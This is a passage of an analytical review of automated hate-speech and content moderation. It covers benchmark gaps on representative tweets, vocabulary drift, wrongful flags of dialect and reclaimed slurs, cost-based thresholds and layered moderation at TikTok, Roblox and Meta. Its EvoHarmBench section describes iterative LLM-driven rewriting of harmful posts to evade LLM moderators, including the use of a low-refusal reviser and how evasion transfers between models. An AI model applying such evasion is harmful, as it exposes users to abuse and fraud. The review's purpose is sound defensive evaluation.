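To reach 90% precision on the platform and still catch 9,000 violations, the detector could wrongly flag only 1,000 permitted posts, or about 0.1% of all permitted posts. An operator whose detector wrongly flags more than that has to raise the threshold, which also raises the miss rate. The 10% miss rate in a published test may therefore come from a threshold that no large platform would use.

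In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference with real posts. They started with all of the about 375 million tweets posted publicly in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. After excluding retweets, they randomly sampled 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where people mainly tweet in English. Three annotators labelled each sampled tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

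The researchers then ran publicly available classifiers, two small language models and Perspective on these 240,000 tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. They compared the results by average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks hateful posts above others. It is the mean of the precision at each hateful post when all posts are ranked from highest score to lowest. If a set's two hateful posts rank first and fourth, precision is 100% at the first and 50% at the fourth, so average precision is 75%.

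Across all detectors, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the representative tweets. The table shows results for Perspective, usually the best detector, in the six languages that all three tests cover.

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Representative tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.1% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% |
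| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% |

Part of the gap arises because average precision depends on how common hateful posts are. A detector that ranks posts at random gets an average precision about equal to the share of hateful posts, which is 50% on a balanced test and 0.7% here. A score of 9.4% is therefore much better than chance, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from hateful posts being rarer and how much from posts being harder to classify.

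The errors suggest that the posts really were harder. Offensive tweets that attacked no group made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Such tweets use the same swear words as hate speech and are from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times as common in Portuguese. The lower ratio in French may help explain why Perspective did so much better in that language. Other false positives included quotations of hate speech and a tweet calling emigration a catastrophe, which would become an attack on immigration if a few letters were changed. A detector that tolerates misspellings could be especially likely to confuse those two statements.

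The targets of hate in the academic datasets also differed from those on Twitter. Political hate was much more common in two-thirds of the Twitter samples than in the corresponding datasets. Detectors did better where the targets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant relation to performance. These relationships are uncertain because there were only twelve samples, with as few as 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan one.

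Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, enlarged the collection to 540,000 tweets and labelled them by Twitter's own rules. On average across the eight languages, only 0.29% were hateful. Unlike the earlier study, theirs did not count attacks on political groups as hate, which probably explains much of the difference. The share of violations therefore depends on the definition used, even for one platform on one day.

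The follow-up also tested GPT-5.1, a much stronger language model than the two in the first study, but it achieved high recall only with very low precision. No threshold gave any of the other detectors both high recall and high precision. Their rankings were still useful, since about half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. If 0.29% of all tweets are hateful, about one in 22 of those top-scoring tweets would be hateful.

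The two studies show how far ordinary scores fall on representative posts, but neither recorded which tweets contained obfuscated text, so they don't show how much of the hate speech that detectors missed had altered spelling.

### Programs and people alter text differently

Programs usually alter text by rules that a defender can often reverse. Bitton and colleagues' normaliser would have seemed like a nearly complete defence if it had been tested only on program-made fonts and look-alike letters, but it barely helped with texts that people had altered by hand. NoisyHate avoids part of this problem by using spellings from real posts.

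Automated alterations can also make a detector look worse than it is. Some remove the insult instead of disguising it (as in many of the examples discarded from TaeBench), and others change more words than a person would. An operator can't tell whether such a test overstates or understates performance without also testing on human-written perturbations.

### Fixed tests get old

Words can change meaning after a test appears. "Gammon", a kind of ham, has also become a political insult. *HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful vocabulary over more than a century, cites earlier studies in which classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

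In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) examined whether a good score on a fixed test predicts how well a model handles such changes. They ranked 20 models on four established tests, including HateCheck, and on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The correlations between the fixed-test and Reddit rankings ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, where 1 would mean that the models were in the same order.

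With so few models, those figures are compatible with no relationship. The fixed tests apparently gave little guidance about the Reddit posts, but the study doesn't show that a good score predicts a bad result. The posts also differ from the fixed tests in more than age, because they come from a Singaporean dataset.

Most models scored lower at identifying hateful posts over the six years. GPT-4o's F1 score on them fell from 0.76 to 0.60. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely on older associations between words and meanings, but a changing mix of posts probably explains most of this drop. One model never correctly flagged a hateful post, and its scores on the other posts imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%. F1 falls when a category becomes rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about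 0.64.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of new vocabulary. The researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newer synonym, such as "doomscrolling". The label should have stayed the same, but GPT-4o changed it for 9.4% of the sentences and Perspective for 2.9%. Six of the 20 models changed it for more than 10%. Most of the new terms were not coded insults, so a new word can apparently affect a decision even when nobody intends it to.

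Training classifiers against human attackers didn't stop their performance from declining over time either. Of the classifiers from the four rounds of *Learning from the Worst*, in which annotators tried to fool each new version, the first-round one did best on the Reddit posts and was least affected by new words.

### An average of 87% can hide a rate of 60%

Suppose that 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts violate the rules and that 1,000 of those are obfuscated.

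| Violating posts | Number | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spelling | 9,000 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Obfuscated | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% |

The detector misses obfuscated posts at four times the rate of plain ones, yet its overall detection rate is only three percentage points below its rate on plain posts. If an update stopped it from catching any obfuscated posts, its overall detection rate would still be 81%.

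The average also affects what developers work on. Raising detection of plain violations from 90% to 91% catches 90 more posts. Catching 90 more obfuscated posts would require raising their detection rate from 60% to 69%, which is probably much harder, so a team judged only on the overall figure has little reason to work on obfuscated text.

The detector catches 87% of violations only while one violation in ten is obfuscated. If that share rose to half, it would catch 75%. Improving the filter could itself cause such a shift, because people whose plain posts are newly blocked have more reason to alter them.

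Reporting the two rates separately would solve the problem, but a random sample contains too few obfuscated posts to estimate the detector's rate on them precisely. If 1% of posts are violations and 10% of those are obfuscated, 20,000 random posts, as many as HateDay has for each language, would include about 200 violations, 20 of them obfuscated. If the detector caught 12 of those 20, its true detection rate for obfuscated violations could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. An operator therefore needs a random sample to estimate precision and a separate collection of several hundred obfuscated posts to estimate how many the detector misses.

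*Beyond Hate* (2026) also warns that similar accuracy or F1 scores can hide very different errors. Among the same million posts, a detector that catches 8,000 of the 10,000 violations and wrongly flags 8,000 permitted posts has an F1 of 0.615. A detector that catches 5,000 violations and wrongly flags 1,250 permitted posts has the same F1, although it misses half of the violations instead of a fifth.

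Most tests also check only whether a model assigns the right label. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that a model that tests well may still behave poorly once a platform uses its scores to decide whether to allow, remove or review a post. If altered spelling lowers an insult's score from 0.97 to 0.80, a test with a threshold of 0.5 counts both versions as caught. A platform that removes posts above 0.95 and sends those above 0.7 to a reviewer would remove the original immediately but leave the altered version for review.

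### Letting the evader try again

HateCheck, NoisyHate and HateDay are static tests, which evaluate a system on a fixed set of texts. In an adaptive test, a person or program revises the texts in response to the system's decisions, as ToxicTrap did when it searched again for weaknesses in retrained classifiers.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) applied this approach to LLM moderators. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. A language model selected posts that seemed to contain deliberate evasion, and five professional moderators labelled them. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam.

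The researchers first gave the unchanged posts to seven leading language models. They then sorted similar posts into 229 small groups and had another language model revise each group for up to twelve rounds. In each round, the model under test judged the revised posts, and a comparison model checked whether a reader could still recognise the original meaning. The revising model used both results to adjust its general approach to the group. A revised post counted as missed only if it passed moderation and kept its meaning.

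| Moderator | Missed as posted | Missed after revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

A static test on the same posts would have produced the figures in the middle column, where the best and worst models are about 12 points apart. After revision, the gap was nearly 16 points. Abuse was the hardest category to get past the moderators, with an average of 62.5% after revision, and pornography the easiest, with 91.7%.

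The results depend on which model revises the posts. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp because it refused fewer requests than the leading models. Its revisions succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro for 73.0% of the posts. With Qwen3-32B as the reviser, the rate was 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed without any revision. GPT-5.5 succeeded with only 12.3%, because it refused, added warnings or wrote harmless text in about four-fifths of cases. The 73.0% therefore reflects DeepSeek's skill as well as Gemini's weakness, and a more capable reviser could raise it.

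Jian and colleagues also tried to strengthen three smaller open models by training them on 5,000 ordinary moderation examples, half of them harmful. After a new series of revisions, the average miss rate was 91.0%, compared with 91.3% for the untrained versions. One model improved by three points and another got worse by two. The training may have helped with posts in their original form, but Jian and colleagues don't report those results for these models. None of the training examples had been revised in response to a moderator, so adversarial training, which would include such examples, might help more.

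### What the 80.3% measures

These figures come from posts that another moderation system had already missed, so they don't mean that leading models miss 38% of all obfuscated posts, let alone 80%. Suppose a platform caught 900 of 1,000 obfuscated violations and missed 100. A new moderator that misses 38 of those 100 might catch all of the other 900, for an overall miss rate of 3.8%. It might also miss some of the 900, but a collection of missed posts can't show how many. The collection also leaves out some difficult posts, because violations that no user noticed or reported never entered it.

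The instructions also told each model not to block too much and to pass a post when the evidence was insufficient. They were the same before and after revision, so leniency alone can't explain the increase in misses, but stricter instructions would probably have lowered both miss rates. It is unknown how many permitted posts the models would then have wrongly flagged, because the test contained no permitted posts. The instructions also made the task easier, since each prompt named the kind of violation to look for, which a platform doesn't know in advance.

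The comparison model also made mistakes. Human annotators agreed that 228 of 272 revised posts it had accepted were still harmful, but they also recognised harm in 128 of 166 it had rejected. Jian and colleagues' conclusion that their success rates are lower bounds doesn't follow, because they chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts for the check, while accepted posts are far more common in the main results. If the same error rates apply there, the true average is between 67% and 83%, which is still well above 38.4%.

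Finally, the study tested language models that were given only the text. A platform can also check where a link leads, how old the account is, and whether it has just sent the same message to 200 people. An evader has to get past these checks too, though they are likely to matter more for fraud and spam than for a personal insult.

### Limits on attempts and feedback

The revising model had advantages that a social media user lacks. After each round, it received the moderator's written reasons for every decision. It could also submit up to 25 posts in each of twelve rounds, or 300 in total, without having its account suspended.

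A platform can limit how many attempts an evader gets. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the evader would get through 49% of the time with three attempts and 93% with twelve. Real attempts aren't independent, because an evader learns from each failure. In EvoHarmBench, success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a limit of a dozen attempts would prevent little. A platform would have to act after the first few to make much difference.

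Even a strict limit on attempts applies to each account separately. One person can open several accounts, and a hundred people who share what worked can make a hundred attempts without any of them trying twice. Limits therefore work better against someone acting alone than against an organised group.

The platform can also issue a bare decision or quietly demote a post, without a written reason that would show an evader which part of the post gave it away. Delaying decisions slows the evader too. If each decision arrives a day later, twelve rounds take almost two weeks. However, withholding reasons also leaves people whose permitted posts disappear without an explanation.

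Evaders can still practise on a different model. To measure how well this works, the researchers took 1,000 posts that DeepSeek had revised against each of three moderators and tested them, unchanged, on the other two.

| Moderator | Missed as posted | Missed after revision against another model | Missed after revision against this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 48.7–52.8% | 73.1% |
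| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 50.3–52.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 52.9–55.4% | 73.0% |

Jian and colleagues report that the revised posts kept 66% to 73% of their success against an unfamiliar moderator. These figures overstate the transfer, because the models already missed about a third of the posts before any revision. Relative to that baseline, about 40% to 50% of the increase carried over.

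The middle column shows roughly what a platform could gain by allowing only one attempt and revealing nothing beforehand. The evader would still get about half of these posts through, compared with almost three-quarters when the moderator explains each decision. All three models worked from the same written instructions, so practicing on one may have prepared the evader unusually well for another. Keeping a platform's detailed instructions private could make such practice less useful, but no one has run the experiment with different instructions or with the reasons withheld.

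## What does stricter detection cost people who are not evading anything?

Stricter detection catches more obfuscated abuse, but it also flags more permitted posts, many of them from people whose ordinary writing resembles abuse or evasion. An operator can make detection stricter by lowering the flagging threshold for every post or by treating odd spelling as a warning sign, and the two methods spread the errors differently.

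### 200 more catches and 9,900 more wrongful flags

In the earlier example of a million posts, 10,000 broke the rules. Of those, 1,000 used obfuscated text, and the detector caught 600 of them. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold until the detector catches 800, and the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 3%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated violations caught | 600 | 800 | +200 |
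| Permitted posts wrongly flagged | 19,800 | 29,700 | +9,900 |

The platform wrongly flags about 50 more permitted posts for each additional obfuscated violation it catches. To reduce that to one permitted post per violation, the false-positive rate could rise by only 0.02 percentage points.

Unlike a rule against odd spelling, a lower threshold also catches more violations in plain spelling. If detection of those rose from 90% to 95%, the platform would catch another 450 posts, and the number of wrongful flags per catch would fall to about 15.

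Such a rule also concentrates the errors on fewer people. Suppose 5% of permitted posts, or 49,500, contain a spelling that the rule treats as suspicious, and the rule wrongly flags a fifth of them. That again makes 9,900 wrongful flags and raises the overall false-positive rate by one point, but the rate rises by 20 points for posts with those spellings and not at all for the rest. Models can behave this way without an explicit rule. In SinoGlyphBench, altered characters raised the false-positive rate by 4.7 points.

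### Errors in five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024 for their audit, *Lost in Moderation*. They used four existing datasets in which roughly half of the texts are hateful or toxic. The table shows the results for two of them: Civil Comments, which has longer comments, and HateXplain, which has short posts.

| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, harmful missed | HateXplain, harmless flagged | HateXplain, harmful missed |
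|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

Google's service had the lowest miss rate and the highest rate of wrongful flags on both datasets. On Civil Comments, Amazon's miss rate was only about six points higher and it wrongly flagged far fewer comments, so Google's low miss rate there didn't require so many wrongful flags. The wrongful flag rates on HateXplain are probably much higher than a platform would see on everyday chat, because harmless posts in a hate speech dataset tend to share words with the hateful ones.

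To compare groups, the researchers mostly calculated AUC on samples in which half of the comments concerned one group. These are the results for Civil Comments. Ranking the comments at random would give an AUC of 50%.

| Service | Women | Black people | LGBTQ people | Muslims | Disabled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95% | 86% | 85% | 89% | 96% |
| Google | 61% | 66% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
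| Microsoft | 73% | 58% | 60% | 63% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 79% | 73% | 72% | 74% | 83% |
| Perspective | 94% | 87% | 86% | 89% | 95% |

All five services did worse on the LGBTQ sample than on the one about women, though for Google the difference was one point. AUC doesn't show whether a service wrongly flags comments about a group or misses abuse against it. The study also gives error rates for Google's service on ToxiGen, the dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups. The service's false-positive rate reached 99% for the worst-affected groups, Jewish and disabled people. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

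In another test, the researchers changed only the group named in a sentence, for example from "straight" to "gay". Sentences about gay people scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. If a harmless sentence scores 0.40 with "straight" and 0.64 with "gay", a platform with a threshold of 0.7 publishes both versions. If it lowers the threshold to 0.6 to catch more disguised insults, it flags only the version about gay people.

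Two of the researchers then looked for the causes of 928 wrongful flags. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 6% to 27% of them, depending on the service. Counter speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, accounted for 6% to 9%, dialect for 1% to 7%, and reclaimed words for up to 10%. These are shares of each service's errors, so Google's 1% for dialect may only mean that it made many other errors.

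They also examined 1,086 hateful statements that the services had missed. Altered spelling explained at most 3% of any service's misses, while implicit hate explained 19% to 28%. Treating odd spelling as suspicious would therefore catch very few additional statements like these. The share could be higher elsewhere, because these datasets were not collected to test obfuscation.

### Reclaimed slurs

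People targeted by a slur sometimes reclaim it, using it among themselves to express pride or solidarity. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 posts that each contained one of three such slurs. Members of the targeted groups had judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

The systems' agreement with those judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed in Black communities. A system that called every use reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both after receiving definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard, a safety classifier designed mainly to screen chatbot requests, flagged every reclaimed use.

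An operator might try exempting reclaimed language in the policy. Chance and Chang tested this with ShieldGemma, a Google model that scores text against a written policy. The exemption lowered violation scores by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that it distinguished them somewhat, but the exemption would still let more abuse through.

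The correct answer is uncertain, since agreement among annotators from the same community was only 0.06 to 0.21 on a similar scale. The posts and judgments came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly titled study of extremist forums. The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to their group, and if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the answers about outsiders more closely than those about group members. A platform using those scores would in effect treat community members as outsiders.

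### Dialects and mixed scripts

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared the scores that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gives to African American English and Standard American English. On average, toxicity scores were 1.8 times as high for African American English, and "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many posts cross a threshold, since both averages could be low. But whatever the threshold, a harmless post whose dialect raises its score is closer to being flagged.

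Part of the bias comes from the people who label training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. A rule that flags nonstandard spelling would add a second penalty for writers who spell words the way their dialect pronounces them.

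People who write one language in another's script face a similar problem. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters, so one word can have several common spellings, none of them intended to evade a filter. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements and harmless look-alikes. More capable systems separated the two better in nine of the languages, but results for Arabic and romanised Hindi stayed near chance. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because if a system ranks statements no better than chance, catching 80% of the hateful ones means flagging about 80% of the harmless ones too.

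### People who use algospeak lawfully

In a 2022 poll, nearly a third of American social media users said they had used emoji or alternative phrases to get around moderation. Many do this for innocent reasons. Members of a support group write "unalive" when they discuss suicide, people giving sexual health advice write "seggs", and survivors of sexual assault on TikTok have used "mascara" as a code word.

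If a platform counts the disguise as evidence of a violation, it penalises these people for trying to avoid a wrongful flag. They then have a reason to invent another word, which fewer readers will understand. Coded words already confuse some readers. The actress Julia Fox left an apparently unsympathetic comment on a "mascara" post because she didn't know the word's coded meaning, and later apologised.

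A fairer approach is to change "seggs" back to "sex" and judge the sentence as if the writer had used the normal word. But if the classifier wrongly flags health advice containing "sex", this brings back the error the writer was trying to avoid.

### Missed abuse harms many of the same people

Whether stricter detection is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, as well as on the count of 9,900 wrongful flags against 200 catches. A death threat that reaches its target does more harm than a short delay to a joke. Sabadin and colleagues argue that wrongful flags and missed abuse both happen because systems judge vocabulary instead of what a message does. Raising the threshold for flagging to spare speakers of a dialect also leaves them less protected from abuse.

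Hartmann and colleagues found that the moderation services too often flagged harmless posts by LGBTQ people and too often missed abuse against them. Shukla and colleagues found that Twitch's AutoMod missed 98% of the hate against people with mental disabilities in some of the datasets they used. The consequences can extend beyond the platform. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment, commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

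A low false-positive rate can therefore be misleading. On ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless statements but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. A system that never flagged romanised Hindi would have a false-positive rate of zero in that language but give its speakers no protection.

There is still limited evidence that the same people face both wrongful flags and missed abuse. Researchers have mostly documented dialect penalties in English and missed abuse in languages with little training data. In a test by Sabadin and colleagues, only one system had its highest rates of both errors in the same language. They propose detecting behaviour such as a demand for secrecy or money, but nobody has tested this remedy because the necessary test sets don't exist.

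### A threshold for each kind of harm

An operator doesn't have to be equally strict about everything. Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks a rule, *M* the cost of missing a violation and *W* the cost of a wrongful flag. Flagging is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

The costs are value judgments, so the ones below are only examples.

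| Harm | Judgment about the costs | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | A miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful flag | 0.10 |
| Personal insult | Both errors are equally bad | 0.50 |
| Swearing | A wrongful flag is four times as bad as a miss | 0.80 |

With separate thresholds for threats and swearing, the operator can flag disguised threats without also flagging every oddly spelled swear word. With a single threshold of 0.5, the operator would miss many threats and remove a lot of harmless swearing.

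The formula works only if *p* is the real probability on that platform. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation in a dataset where half the posts are violations. On a platform where 1% are, the same score means only about a 2.3% chance, even if the posts are otherwise similar. Operators get little help with this, since only one of the five services in *Lost in Moderation*, Perspective, offered real guidance on choosing a threshold.

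Stricter detection of serious harms can also wrongly flag speakers of some dialects more than others. An operator would probably choose a low threshold for identity-based hate, the category in which Ghimire found the largest gap between dialects. The operator should measure wrongful flags separately for each dialect before lowering the threshold.

### Review, milder penalties and appeal

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it costs |
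|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds by harm | Most swearing and mild insults | More wrongful flags in the strictest categories |
| Review before removal | Permitted posts that a reviewer understands | Reviewers' time, and a delay during which abuse stays up or permitted posts stay hidden |
| Warning label or reduced reach | Some access to the post | Some abuse stays visible, and authors may not notice that fewer people see their posts |
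| Appeal after removal | A chance to get the post back | Effort by the author, often after the conversation has ended |

Reviewing flagged posts before removing them prevents the most wrongful removals, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. In the million-post example, the lower threshold produces at least 10,100 additional flags. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 84 hours, or 25 minutes for each additional obfuscated violation caught. A platform can justify that time more easily for threats than for insults.

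Reviewers also make mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues warn that reviewers may trust a classifier's high score too readily and repeat its errors. Telling reviewers a post's likely dialect might help, as it did with annotators. Chance and Chang recommend human review wherever a post's meaning depends on who is speaking. But even reviewers from the community a reclaimed slur targets will often disagree about its use, so a warning label may be better than removal when the intent remains unclear.

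Appeals need fewer staff because only some users file them, but for the same reason they correct few errors. If users appealed 5% of the 9,900 wrongly flagged posts and won every time, the platform would restore 495 posts and leave 9,405 errors in place. People also can't appeal if they don't know that the platform has demoted their post. A reply that challenges an insult loses most of its value if the platform restores it two days later, when the people it was meant for have stopped reading.

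## How do platforms combine filters, language models and human review?

Large platforms usually check posts in layers. A cheap classifier screens every post, a slower language model judges those with suspicious or uncertain scores, and people decide the hardest cases. Their decisions also provide new training labels. Platforms can afford the language model and human review because only some posts need them, but a harmful post that the classifier scores as harmless never reaches either.

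### Why the best check can't run on everything

TikTok users published more than 42.2 billion videos between April and June 2026, or about 464 million a day, according to allAfrica's *TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos for Platform Violations in Kenya*. If a person took 30 seconds to judge each video, TikTok would need about 480,000 reviewers working eight hours every day.

Running a large model on every post is also expensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that platforms earn very little per post and that moderation brings in no direct revenue, so moderation teams face constant pressure to cut costs. Users expect their posts to appear immediately, so a check must either run very quickly, which limits its accuracy, or run after publication, when people may already have seen the post.

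In *Filter-And-Refine*, TikTok researchers Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a layered system for checking videos. The first layer compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and passes on only similar ones, which removed 97.5% of the traffic. A larger model that processes both images and text judged the rest. The researchers report that the system used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on everything, although running it on 2.5% of the videos should take at least 2.5%.

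In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system took 41% more enforcement actions on average, and adding the large model improved precision by 19%. At TikTok's 2026 volume, 2.5% of videos would still be almost 12 million a day, enough to need about 12,000 reviewers, so a model also has to do most of the second round of checks.

### What the first layer discards

In an earlier invented example, replacing one letter of "stupid" with an asterisk lowered a comment's score from 0.80 to 0.25. Suppose a platform publishes comments scoring below 0.3 and sends the rest to an LLM moderator. The original comment would go to the LLM, but the platform would publish the altered one immediately, even though the LLM could probably have worked out the missing letter.

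The share of violations a platform catches overall is the share that the first layer passes to the LLM, multiplied by the share of those that the LLM catches. The table applies this to the earlier example of a million posts, with invented detection rates.

| | Plain spelling | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed on by the first layer | 8,550 | 600 |
| Caught by an LLM | 7,695 | 480 |
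| Caught by a perfect LLM | 8,550 | 600 |

The LLM receives only 60% of obfuscated posts and catches 80% of those, so the whole system catches 48%. Even a perfect LLM would raise that to no more than 60%.

A test that starts at the second layer leaves out any violations the first layer discarded. Wang and colleagues at TikTok drew their 50,000 test videos from those the first layer had passed to the second, so their offline results don't account for these violations. They acknowledge that the first layer may miss violations.

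The operator can lower the threshold for passing posts on to well below the threshold for removal, because passing on a permitted post uses some computation but doesn't by itself remove anything. Suppose the first layer passes on 50,000 of the million posts, and doubling that number brings another 150 obfuscated violations to the LLM. The LLM would catch 120 of them, so each additional catch would take about 417 extra checks. Normalising the text before the first layer scores it takes less computation, though it doesn't help with coded language.

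Most of the posts that reviewers see are ones the first layer has already escalated, so retraining that layer on their decisions helps less than it could. To find out what the first layer misses, the platform also has to review some low-scoring posts. In the example, the 950,000 posts that the first layer publishes include 400 obfuscated violations. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about four of them, and reviewing it at 30 seconds per post would take about 83 hours.

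### When the LLM should hand a post to a person

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats this choice as a comparison of costs. In a simplified version of the rule, *e* is the probability that the LLM is wrong, *E* is the cost of a wrong decision and *H* is the cost of a human review. The system should escalate the post when

*eE* > *H*

If preventing a mistake is worth 20 reviews, the system should escalate to a human reviewer whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5%. For a threat of violence, where preventing a mistake might be worth 200 reviews, it should escalate whenever the chance is above 0.5%. The rule assumes that the reviewer gets the answer right.

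*e* is hard to estimate because the bunched probabilities that Liu and colleagues found in reasoning models can make a wrong answer look as certain as a right one. *LLM Performance Predictors* proposes learning to predict when the LLM's judgment is unreliable instead of trusting its stated confidence. Obfuscation makes unreliable judgments harder to detect, because a model that reads the Chinese sound-alike insult as an ordinary remark about a building may give no sign that its answer needs checking.

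### Roblox's chat filter

The game platform Roblox has to check chat messages while people are playing. *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (Roblox, 2026) describes three components. Rules let staff block new kinds of content within minutes of a real-world event. Specialised models, trained from a larger model on real and simulated messages, check for known kinds of violation. Since March 2026, messages that these models can't classify confidently have gone to much larger models that can use more context. Roblox says that extremely large models don't work in real time and that their errors often increase false positives, which is presumably why the system sends them only some of the messages.

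The filter used to replace prohibited text with hash marks. It now rewrites profanity, so that "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!", and everyone in the chat sees a notice that the message was changed. The original message still counts as a violation against the sender. Other kinds of prohibited text still appear as hash marks.

Roblox says the combined system is better at detecting letters replaced with numbers or symbols, as well as more sophisticated attempts to get past the filter, but it gives no figures for either. Its only figure is a 20-fold cut in missed messages that share or request personal information, such as phone numbers. It doesn't give the original miss rate or say what happened to false positives.

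Roblox acknowledges that its specialised models are poor at detecting terms that are still evolving. A new code word could therefore get past them without lowering their confidence enough to trigger a check by the larger models.

Rewriting also shows the sender what the filter flagged. This helps players who didn't know the rule, but it also helps people who are testing spellings to evade the filter. In an earlier Roblox experiment, warnings and time-outs reduced the number of filtered messages by 5%. Players may have sworn less, or they may have disguised it better. Penalties resulting from abuse reports also fell, by 6%, which fits the first explanation better because other players can often read a disguised insult and report it.

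### What Meta and TikTok disclose

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta says that in early tests the tools caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and reduced the error rate by more than 60%.

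Meta plans to give software more of the repetitive work, along with areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales. People will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police. Drug sellers have a strong reason to obfuscate their posts, so the models' ability to read obfuscated text will matter more, but Meta's announcement includes no test of that ability.

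TikTok was piloting language models in moderation by 2025, according to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*. In the second quarter of 2026, automated systems accounted for 97.4% of the videos it removed worldwide, and it removed 99.5% before any user reported them. 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan* adds that staff review more complex cases, including some that users have reported. Both percentages are shares of the videos TikTok removed, so undetected disguised violations don't lower them.

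The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In its report for July to December 2025, TikTok said that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

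The same outlet's *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives an accuracy of 99.1% for the second half of 2024. The 2025 report included comments for the first time, so its lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok's systems got worse. If the percentages apply to all 112 million removals in the 2025 report, about 2.5 million automated decisions in six months were not confirmed as accurate.

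An accuracy of 97.6% is closer to precision than to recall, because it covers the systems' decisions against content and doesn't count the violations they left up. Platforms can also report recall in the common format, but they can calculate it only if they have a good estimate of the violations they missed.

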